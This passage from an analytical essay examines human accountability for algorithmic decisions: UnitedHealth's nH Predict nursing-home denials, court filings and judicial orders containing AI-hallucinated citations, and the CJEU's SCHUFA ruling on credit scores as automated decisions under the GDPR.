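Only a physician could deny care. Case managers assembled the records, ran the program, and either pressed for more time or recommended a denial. The target applied to the case managers and, as far as the documents show, not to the physicians. A physician who was free to disagree with the forecast could therefore still depend on a file prepared by someone whose job was safer if the patient left on time.

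Because of the target, case managers could be penalized for overriding the forecast, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. One case manager, Amber Lynch, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. Other former employees said that managers questioned staff who repeatedly sought longer stays and asked whether they needed retraining.

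The company also gave case managers a training document on how to defend the forecast when a nurse said that a patient wasn't safe to leave. It told them to explain that the projection came from comparable patients and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. But the question makes the nursing home prove that the patient is an exception, even though the forecast gives no reason to think the patient is average.

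naviHealth replied that the target was one of several measures, that missing it led supervisors to look for the reasons, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. That may be how the company intended it to work. Even so, a case manager can only change an average by changing how long individual patients stay.

Some case managers still pressed for more care, but physicians overruled them. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were denying further care to patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said the company was unaware of these complaints and trained physicians to read the whole file. Without the patients' records, it is hard to say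 whether the denials broke Medicare's rules.

### The insurer's position

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide and that only physicians deny care. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), from a class action over the program, its lawyers say that staff use the forecast to plan discharges and to help decide when to review a patient's need for care. The case manager sets the final schedule. If a review finds that the patient may no longer qualify, a physician examines the case individually under Medicare's criteria.

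Even on this account, the forecast influences when someone asks whether a patient should leave. That is a sensible use of it, as long as the answer is based on the patient's condition that day.

The lawyers go further and state that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict in prior authorization reviews to deny care". These reviews cover requests made before a patient enters a nursing home. The lawyers cite a paragraph of a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, but she doesn't say this in that paragraph. She says there that from 2019 until May 2023, the normal procedure was for staff to run an nH Predict report when they referred such a request to a medical director. Elsewhere she states that naviHealth doesn't use the program to deny care. She doesn't explain why staff ran a report then, or whether the medical directors read it.

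naviHealth also described the program differently to different audiences. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a spokesperson says that the predictions "are estimates only", while the company's website told insurers that its technology could significantly reduce the cost of unnecessary care.

Insurers have good reason to review long nursing home stays and reduce unnecessary care. Nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and an insurer that paid for every day they requested would waste public money. Most people would also rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. But these reasons don't justify treating a predicted recovery time as a finding about the patient.

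### What appeals can show

Federal records show that insurers or outside reviewers eventually overturn most denials of skilled nursing care, according to Ross and Herman. This probably describes only the denials that patients appealed, since a denial normally has to be appealed before anyone overturns it, and only a fraction of patients appeal. It therefore doesn't show that most denials are wrong.

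Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. Even if every appeal reaches the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere between

*a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

With invented values of 2% for *a* and 80% for *r*, the range is 1.6% to 99.6%. The true figure depends almost entirely on the patients who didn't appeal. Some of them may have agreed they were ready to go home, while others may have been too ill or tired to appeal.

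Repeated denials also make appeal success rates harder to interpret. Gloria Bent successfully appealed two denials for her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery in 2022. A third denial came a few days after her second win, and she lost that appeal. This would count as a success rate of two-thirds, but Gary still had to go home. He returned to hospital the next day, where doctors treated him for bacterial meningitis. One former case manager said that naviHealth almost always issued a new denial after a patient won. The company said there could be good reasons for a new denial, for example if someone had since installed a ramp at the patient's home.

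A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, either. nH Predict projected a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying shortly afterwards. She still couldn't put weight on the leg, and staff were moving her with a mechanical lift. She lost her first two appeals, one of which an outside contractor decided. In November 2020 a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for her treatment in full. The bill had reached almost $40,000.

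### The class action

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, and the court must decide whether the company kept that promise.

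This is close to the central problem with having a human in the loop. If a physician signed every denial, UnitedHealth can say that physicians decided, so the patients need to show that the program had in effect replaced them.

The plaintiffs have won access to much of the evidence that could settle this. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors involved, but not the program's source code or data. It must identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial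 case*.

The order cites a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company adopted nH Predict and naviHealth's review system together, so the increase doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed. The magistrate judge left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

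By February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents, but little of their content appears to be public. Druga's account of the reports that staff ran until May 2023 is one of the more informative disclosures so far. The best public evidence about the targets still comes from STAT.

In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. The patients argue, among other theories, that they overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the review process they had paid for. Under this theory, they might not have to prove that each denial was medically wrong.

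If the 300 cases show that payments usually stopped near the forecast date, that alone won't prove that physicians deferred to the program. Payments would also stop near that date if the forecasts were accurate or if reviews were scheduled around them. Physicians' decisions in cases where the nursing notes or the case manager supported a longer stay would be more revealing.

### Rules that require a physician

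Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances rather than on an algorithm that ignores them. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending care. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. A judge had already applied the same principle in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), holding that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual assessment that blanket rules couldn't replace.

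The word "alone" leaves the same loophole as the police rule against relying "solely" on a facial recognition match. A physician who cites the prediction and adds a sentence about the patient's progress hasn't relied on the prediction alone. An insurer can also argue that nH Predict accounts for individual circumstances, since it uses the patient's age, diagnosis and abilities. The duty to reassess is more useful because it requires evidence about the patient's present condition. In Walter's case, that evidence favoured a longer stay. But the reassessment will be less reliable if whoever gathers the evidence has a target for discharging patients on time.

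California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, is more explicit. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history. An AI tool may not base its determination solely on group data or replace the professional's decision. According to naviHealth, physicians there already made every denial. A physician who merely signed a denial that a forecast implied would break the California law, but proving it would require evidence of what the physician had considered.

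The California law also probably does little for Medicare Advantage patients. *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, the law firm AGG's commentary on the *Lokken* ruling, suggests that state-law claims may survive only if they don't address the same subject matter as the federal standards or interfere with them. A state rule on who may deny care, and how, would be hard to separate from those standards.

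European data-protection law approaches the problem differently, by asking how heavily the final decision draws on the score.

Neither the federal agency's statements nor California's AI provisions directly address performance targets for the staff who prepare the file. A ban on tying those targets to a forecast would be easier to enforce than a rule about physicians' reasoning, because companies write their targets down.

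## AI research in legal briefs and court orders

The rules on insurance denials try to ensure that a physician really makes the decision. Courts have an older, simpler rule that whoever signs a document is responsible for what it says. Lawyers and judges' staff have recently strained this rule by using AI language models for legal research. These models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist or a quotation that no judge wrote.

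Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in minutes, so citation errors are much easier to catch than a bad estimate of a bridge's remaining life. Yet in 2025 such errors got past several lawyers at once, and in two American courts they ended up in judges' orders.

### An outline sent between two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Jackie Lacey sued her insurer in California over its handling of a claim. By April 2025 the two sides were arguing about which internal documents State Farm could withhold. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed by the court as special master to handle such disputes, asked each side for a short brief. Lacey had lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates.

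Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial, so he emailed his colleagues at K&L Gates an outline for the brief. He had researched it partly with Google's Gemini and two legal AI tools. He didn't tell them he had used AI, and they didn't ask. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the draft. He checked the cases he had found himself, but he had once worked at Ellis George and believed the cases in the outline were "already cite checked". Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, commented on the draft and presumed somebody would check the citations before filing. Copeland's firm filed the brief with his signature on it, and he assumed the citations had been checked.

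About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases didn't exist and several quotations were fake, although some of the errors were only wrong page numbers. Even a brief spot check would probably have exposed the problem. If someone had picked five of the 27 citations at random, the chance of finding at least one error would have been

1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23),

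or about 89%. Vahedy may well have checked more than five, but he checked the ones he had least reason to doubt.

Wilner found the brief persuasive enough to look up some of its authorities. He couldn't find one of the cases, or a long quotation from another, and asked the lawyers about both. About two hours later they filed a new version without them, and Vahedy told Wilner that they had been included inadvertently. The new version still contained around half a dozen AI errors. Keech later said he had been confident that the problem was limited to what Wilner had noticed. The lawyers had treated Wilner's silence about the other citations as a sign that they were sound, much as people miss problems that an automated system doesn't flag.

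Wilner learned about the AI only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. Even then, Copeland couldn't tell whether one of the tools had supplied false information or he had miscopied something. A saved record of his searches would probably have shown which.

### Why the firms paid

Both firms argued that someone else should have caught the errors. K&L Gates pointed out that it had neither signed nor filed the brief, and that none of its lawyers on the brief had used AI or known that Copeland had. Ellis George replied that Copeland wasn't the main drafter and had expected the drafters to check the cases.

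Wilner accepted the lawyers' account of the facts but held both firms responsible. He wrote that Copeland had put his colleagues "in harm's way" by not telling them where the research came from. But the colleagues had failed to check it, and missed a second chance to do so when Wilner wrote to them. He found that the lawyers' collective conduct was reckless and "tantamount to bad faith".

He ordered the two firms to pay a total of $31,100, about $26,100 for the time he had spent on the problem and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. He also threw out the brief and refused to order any of the disclosure Lacey wanted. He didn't penalize the individual lawyers, because they had fully admitted their mistakes and apologized, and because he considered the affair a "collective debacle".

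Holding a whole organisation to account is one of Bovens's four options, and Wilner applied it here to two firms. It suits a case in which everyone left the checking to someone else, and it gives both firms a reason to improve how they hand over work. It also hides some differences between the people involved. Copeland knew about the AI, had read the California bar's guidance on it, and signed the brief, while Vahedy didn't know that AI was involved. Copeland wrote that the problem "began with me". Lacey lost her request for documents even though Wilner considered her blameless.

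K&L Gates had a policy that blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without special training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. The policy didn't help because the AI's work arrived in an email from a colleague they trusted.

### The same path inside judges' chambers

Wilner wrote that he had almost included the fake material in a judicial order. Less than two months later, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion with similar errors in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The errors had come from his own staff. In a letter to Neals, Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the problems defence lawyers had found in the June 30 opinion. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted passages that weren't in the cited cases, and said judges had refused to dismiss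 lawsuits that they had in fact dismissed.

In his response, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research "without authorization, without disclosure". His chambers banned generative AI for research and drafting, but until then he had told staff about the ban only orally. Drafts normally went through several reviews, including a citation check. He said this early draft had skipped those reviews and been posted to the public docket by mistake.

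In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order in a lawsuit involving a teachers' federation. The July 20 order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted a statute, and cited evidence that wasn't in the record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. Wingate (2025) described Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" and blamed the errors on the release of a draft before it had gone through the usual review.

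Judge Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print the cited cases and attach them to the final version.

A written ban is clearer than an oral one, but the intern had already broken both the judge's rule and the law school's. Wingate's printed cases guard better against invented citations, because an invented case would be missing from the printouts. They would have helped less with his own order, where many of the errors concerned the parties and the evidence. The second clerk could catch those, but only by comparing the draft with the court record. A more thorough review won't help if drafts can still skip it, and neither judge explained who had put an unreviewed draft on the docket or whether he had read it first. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit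 to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) raised the same question of how closely judges check what is issued under their names.

Both judges replaced their orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors. In a footnote to the new CorMedix opinion, the court wrote that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but it did not mention ChatGPT there. Neals described ChatGPT's role two months later, after Grassley asked.

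### Research by a client

In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two judges of the English High Court considered two unrelated cases involving false citations. In one, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on legal research that his client had done, partly with public AI tools. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI*, 18 of 45 authorities cited in witness statements were fictitious or materially misquoted.

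Hussain relied on his client for legal research, the reverse of the usual arrangement. He admitted that he hadn't checked the citations and reported himself to his regulator. A barrister had advised against making the application but hadn't noticed the fictitious cases, according to *Fictitious cases and over-reliance on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Keoghs. The judges called Hussain's failure "lamentable". *Law and error*, a commentary by the bank's lawyers, Stephenson Harwood, reports that they referred him to the regulator but found that his conduct didn't reach the threshold for contempt proceedings.

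The other case began when Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against Haringey council. When the council's solicitor challenged the citations, Forey drafted a reply that called the mistakes "cosmetic errors". Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre handling the claim, approved the draft but asked for "I" and "me" to be changed to "we". A paralegal made the changes and sent the reply.

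This small edit turned one trainee's evasive answer into the whole legal team's position and made the paralegal look like the author. Internal emails later showed that she had only followed instructions, and the High Court found her "not at fault in any way". Without those emails, she could easily have become a moral crumple zone, blamed for what others had decided.

Nobody has established where the five cases came from. Forey denied using AI, though she later said she might have relied on AI-written summaries in search results without realising what they were. She had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice. The judges thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. They decided against starting contempt proceedings for several reasons, including her lack of seniority and questions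 about her supervision, as Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports.

### What a signature promises

English and American courts apply much the same rule, that whoever signs a document vouches for its content, whatever its source. According to the High Court, lawyers must check AI research whether they do it themselves or "rely on the work of others who have done so", just as they must check a trainee's work or an internet search. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that its legal arguments have a proper basis in law, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry.

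Grassley argued that judges should answer for their orders as lawyers answer for their filings. He said that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior colleague, and that judges put their names on their orders just as lawyers do on their filings.

The great advantage of this rule is that someone is always accountable. A court doesn't need to trace an error to a particular program, or even establish that anyone used one. An earlier judge in the Haringey case couldn't determine whether Forey had used AI, but still ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. After Robert Dillon's arrest, by contrast, each police agency could blame another. Lawyers are also able to follow the rule, since they can look up a citation or refuse to sign, whereas a budget director can't check a bridge so easily.

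Courts sometimes hold others responsible as well as the signer. K&L Gates had to pay although it hadn't signed, and the English judges warned that in future cases they would ask whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical measures to prevent misuse. This should make it harder for senior lawyers to leave an unsupervised trainee with all the blame. Forey said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, although her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision.

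The rule's main weakness is that it mostly takes effect after the harm, and penalties deter careless lawyers only if they expect someone to notice their mistakes. Neals's faulty opinion stayed on the docket for about three weeks, until defence lawyers challenged it. Grassley worried that the truth might never come out if the same thing happened to a litigant who was poor or had no lawyer.

The signer also doesn't know which citations to check first. Suppose each citation takes ten minutes to verify, so 27 take four and a half hours. If the signer knows that, say, eight came from an AI tool, those eight take 80 minutes and can come first. A signer without that information must check everything or guess. Lawyers should check everything, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that busy people often won't.

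Rule 11 requires a "reasonable inquiry," but how much checking seems reasonable depends partly on what colleagues have disclosed. A quick look may seem enough for research by a respected partner but careless for research by a chatbot. Wilner largely rejected not knowing about the AI as an excuse when he faulted the K&L Gates lawyers, who hadn't been told about it, for not checking. That is the better policy, because otherwise firms would benefit from not asking whether AI was used.

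### Rules on disclosing AI use

Some judges ask lawyers whether they used AI. After Grassley's inquiry, Judge Cronan in New York began requiring lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that they had "personally reviewed the filing for accuracy". The certification adds little to a lawyer's signature, though having to write it may remind a lawyer to do the review. Disclosure is more useful because it gives the judge and the other side a reason to check the filing closely before relying on it.

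Such a rule would have helped in some of these cases. Copeland knew about the AI and signed the brief, so he would have had to tell Wilner about it or lie. Hussain would have had a reason to ask his client how he had found so many cases. But Forey, who denied using AI, would presumably have disclosed nothing. If Vahedy had signed the *Lacey* brief, he could have declared in good faith that it involved no AI. And lawyers who expect to lose trust by disclosing AI use have a reason to keep quiet.

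AI use is also getting harder to define. Neals distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools, in which AI features are now unavoidable. He and Wingate both note that even their citation-checking software contains AI. A rule requiring disclosure of "any" use could therefore put a disclosure on almost every filing, and judges would learn to ignore the disclosures, as commanders could ignore a warning that applied to most of a target list.

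A more useful disclosure would describe what the tool did. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* describes how Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, disclosed his use of AI in a 2025 decision. He explained that the matter was narrow and procedural, that he had decided it on the documents without a hearing, and that he didn't have to judge anyone's honesty. Readers of his decision can tell that the main risk was a summary leaving something out.

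Courts can also encourage disclosure by going easier on lawyers who speak up. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a lawyer volunteered that she could not verify citations in a colleague's brief, and the court declined to find bad faith. Wilner cited that case when he criticized Lacey's lawyers for not doing the same when they had the chance.

### Federal guidance and the missing count

The American federal judiciary has left most of these choices to individual courts. In a letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) described interim guidance it had sent to judges and staff on July 31, 2025, after both faulty orders. The guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends independently verifying all AI output. Under the guidance, people who use AI and those who approve its use are accountable for the resulting work. It recommends only that users consider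 whether to disclose AI use and to whom.

The Administrative Office meant this guidance to be temporary. In June 2026, each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own AI policy, according to Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that the judiciary's advisers had also agreed to a long delay in separate work on rules for AI-generated evidence while they studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges.

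A smaller survey suggests that the guidance already matters to many judges. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) contacted a random sample of 502 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Of the 112 who responded (22.3%), a majority used AI at least occasionally. The share among all federal judges could be quite different, since judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

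Nobody has an official count of court filings with AI errors. The Administrative Office told Grassley that it knew of such incidents only anecdotally and didn't track them nationally. The usual substitute is AI Hallucination Cases, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, which Murph (2026) mentions in *Guardrails First*, an article on the District of Columbia's courts. The database can't include fake citations that nobody noticed. Cases like Forey's are also hard to classify, because the court never established whether she had used AI.

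## The SCHUFA ruling and European law on relayed scores

A bank that buys a credit score usually can't check it the way a lawyer can check the citations in a colleague's research, because the company that calculated the score keeps its method secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed this problem by ruling that a credit agency can be making a decision about someone when it calculates their score, even though the agency lends no money.

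### A refusal nobody could explain

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness to banks and other businesses. It puts a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group did, much as nH Predict does with nursing-home patients.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman, OQ, whom a lender had turned down after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

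OQ's score was 85.96%, according to the legal scholar Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). If that was her chance of repaying, the risk was higher than the score makes it sound, because about one in seven borrowers like her would default. If a bank lost half of the loan each time (an invented figure), it would lose about 7% of what it lent them, which could easily exceed the interest it earned from them. OQ could not tell whether her score reflected a real risk or one of the entries she disputed.

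After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges noticed that someone in her position could be left without a detailed explanation of the score. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, didn't have to do so in detail if it hadn't decided anything. The judges asked the CJEU whether the score was itself a decision.

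### Article 22 of the GDPR

The answer depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right therefore applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

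Although the article describes a right, the CJEU treats it as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. The ban exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Someone subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", which OQ wanted from SCHUFA.

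SCHUFA argued that the article did not apply to it because it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The lender could also avoid the article if one of its employees had considered the application.

### The Court's reasoning

The CJEU started with the word "decision", which the GDPR doesn't define. According to the preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects. The Court concluded that the word was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

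The second condition was easy to meet because the Court applied it to the score, which SCHUFA calculated automatically, rather than to the refusal of the loan. A bank therefore can't take a score outside Article 22 just by having an employee handle the application.

For the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence clearly had a significant effect on the applicant. Genicot points out that this finding belongs under the first condition, since it is what makes the score a decision and not just a piece of information. His version is easier to follow, because a calculation decides something only if people act on it. When banks nearly always act on a score, it has in practice settled the matter before the application reaches a bank employee.

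The Court then considered what would happen if it treated the score as only preparation for the lender's decision. The agency could avoid the rules on automated decisions even though its score largely determined the outcome. Applicants would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally couldn't give them one. The Court thought this would leave a gap in protection and let companies get around Article 22.

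The court therefore ruled that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The lender can still have duties of its own, because its refusal may be a second automated decision.

The CJEU's "draws strongly" test avoids the loophole in the American rules against relying "solely" on a facial recognition match or on a prediction "alone". The test depends on how much the score influenced the outcome, so adding a weak second reason makes no difference. Under this test, the more a bank's staff over-trust a score, the more likely a court is to treat the score as the decision.

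### Harder cases

The Court didn't say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. Suppose 200 applicants score below a bank's cut-off. The bank overrides one low score in twenty, so it refuses 190 applicants and lends to ten. A low score still leads to refusal in almost all cases, so the ruling probably applies.

But the average may combine two different practices. Perhaps the bank carefully reviews the 20 applicants just below the cut-off, lends to half of them, and refuses the other 180 without further review. The score then decided the outcome for those 180 people, while it was more like advice for the 20. An overall override rate of 5% is therefore poor evidence that the bank considers each case, and a court should ask which applicants' scores the bank overrode.

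A high refusal rate can also make the score look more influential than it is. People with very low scores often have large debts and missed payments, and a bank that had never seen the scores might refuse most of them anyway. Comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it would be more informative, because the two groups should be very similar in other respects. If the bank lends to 85% of those just above and 10% of those just below, lending near the cut-off depends mostly on the score. If the figures are 55% and 50%, it depends little on the score, even if the bank refuses nearly everyone with a very low score.

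Next, suppose a bank considers five factors, one of which is the score. It gives up to 20 points for each and lends to anyone with at least 60. Whatever the score, an applicant with at least 60 points from the other four factors gets the loan, and one with fewer than 40 from them is refused. The score affects the outcome only for applicants in between. A second bank gives up to 60 points for the score and up to ten for each of the other factors, and lends to anyone with at least 50. The other four factors can add up to only 40, so an applicant who gets fewer than ten points for the score can't get a loan.

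Both banks could truthfully say that the score was one of five factors. The ruling probably covers the second bank's use of very low scores. The first bank's case is harder to judge, because it draws strongly on the score for some applicants and not for others. The factors may also overlap. If the bank counts an applicant's existing debts as a separate factor and the agency has already included them in the score, those debts affect the result twice.

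### Objections to the test

Genicot welcomes the ruling but sees a practical problem. The same score can count as an automated decision when one bank buys it but not when another does, depending on how much weight each bank gives it, and the agency can't see how either bank uses it. Yet the GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decisions early, before the agency can know how its customers will use the score. Insurers and employers also use credit scores, and may give them more or less weight than banks do.

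He suggests that one solution is to treat every credit agency score as a decision. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose a person's score for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered it, regardless of how a lender uses the score. This simpler rule gives applicants most of what OQ wanted. Putting every score under Article 22 would also bring in its ban and its exceptions, which seems excessive for a score that a landlord sees but ignores. Europe could adopt the duty to explain without extending the ban and its exceptions to every score.

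Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, raise a different objection in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. They call the ruling's premise questionable because, in their experience, agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors rather than base a decision solely on the score. They also think commentators overstate the ruling's reach, because it doesn't cover a score that is only one non-determining factor in a decision.

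They are right about the ruling's limits, but the contracts are weak evidence of what lenders do. The Wiesbaden judges had found that poor scores nearly always led to refusals. A lender could also comply fully with such a contract and still draw strongly on the score, as the second bank in the example does. These clauses, like the "investigative lead only" warning on facial recognition matches, don't show that the recipient complied.

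The test also gives companies a reason to play down the score. An agency avoids Article 22 if its customers say they barely use the score. If a bank also says that an employee made the final decision, the bank may avoid the article too, leaving the applicant in the same position as OQ at the start of the case. An agency could check how much its scores matter by requiring customers to report how often they refuse people in each score range. Banks have these figures, and a regulator or court could also ask for them instead of relying on each company's account of itself.

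### The sequel in Germany

The ruling didn't ban credit scores, because they might fall under the exception for decisions that national law authorises. Section 31 of Germany's data-protection law set conditions for using scores. For example, a company had to use a scientifically recognised statistical method and couldn't calculate a score from address data alone. But the section regulated the use of scores, not their calculation, and the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law.

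The CJEU sent that question back to the Wiesbaden court and explained that without a valid law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scores and would be breaking the ban. Boardman and Lölfing think the exception for contracts might apply instead, because a lender could argue that it needs the score to conclude the loan agreement.

In February 2024 the German government approved a bill that would have regulated how companies calculate scores as well as how they use them. It would have barred companies from scoring people on their address, name or social media data. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed and Germany held an early election in February 2025.

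### What counts as an explanation

The 2023 ruling made the agency responsible for explaining a score like OQ's, but didn't settle how much it had to explain. The CJEU addressed that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Like SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy when she asked how it had assessed her.

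The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't use either to understand the result. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the outcome.

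In OQ's case, such an explanation might have been that without two missed phone bills, her score would have been 94% instead of about 86%. (These details are invented.) If she had paid the bills, she would know what to dispute. The explanation would be less useful if the data was accurate but weighted unreasonably, because she couldn't tell whether missed phone bills predict missed loan payments. An agency could also choose a true but unhelpful example, such as the effect of being ten years older.

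An agency that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interest against the applicant's. This is a sensible compromise, since someone other than the agency decides what stays secret. But the applicant must pursue the matter that far, and OQ waited more than five years from her complaint just to learn that a score could count as a decision.

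### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the Commission would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The CJEU had relied on that framing when it treated automated decisions as forbidden even if no one complained.

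The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, moved away from this part of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change to the article's structure. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explained the presidency's second draft, which kept the prohibition but loosened the exception for contracts. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

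The April draft would be a large change for credit scoring. A court could currently doubt that a loan decision ever requires an automated score, since bank employees assessed loans long before computers did. Under the draft that argument would fail, and credit agencies might have less need for a national law like Germany's. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Those rights and the quality of the human review would matter more.

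The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems whether or not a person takes part in the decision. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness and some used in hiring, education and policing. Older statistical scoring programs may not count as AI under the Act, so some credit scores could fall outside it.

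Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The article also names automation bias, and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system. Laws rarely recognise this problem explicitly, but awareness is a modest goal. The training that Skitka and colleagues tested didn't reduce omission errors, and awareness doesn't change the personal consequences of a wrong override.

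The article is stricter about identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify such an identification before anyone acts on it. If Florida had had this rule, O'Connell could not have relied on a single emailed match, though two people checking the same poor photograph could still make the same mistake. EU or national law can exempt the police from the rule where it would be disproportionate.

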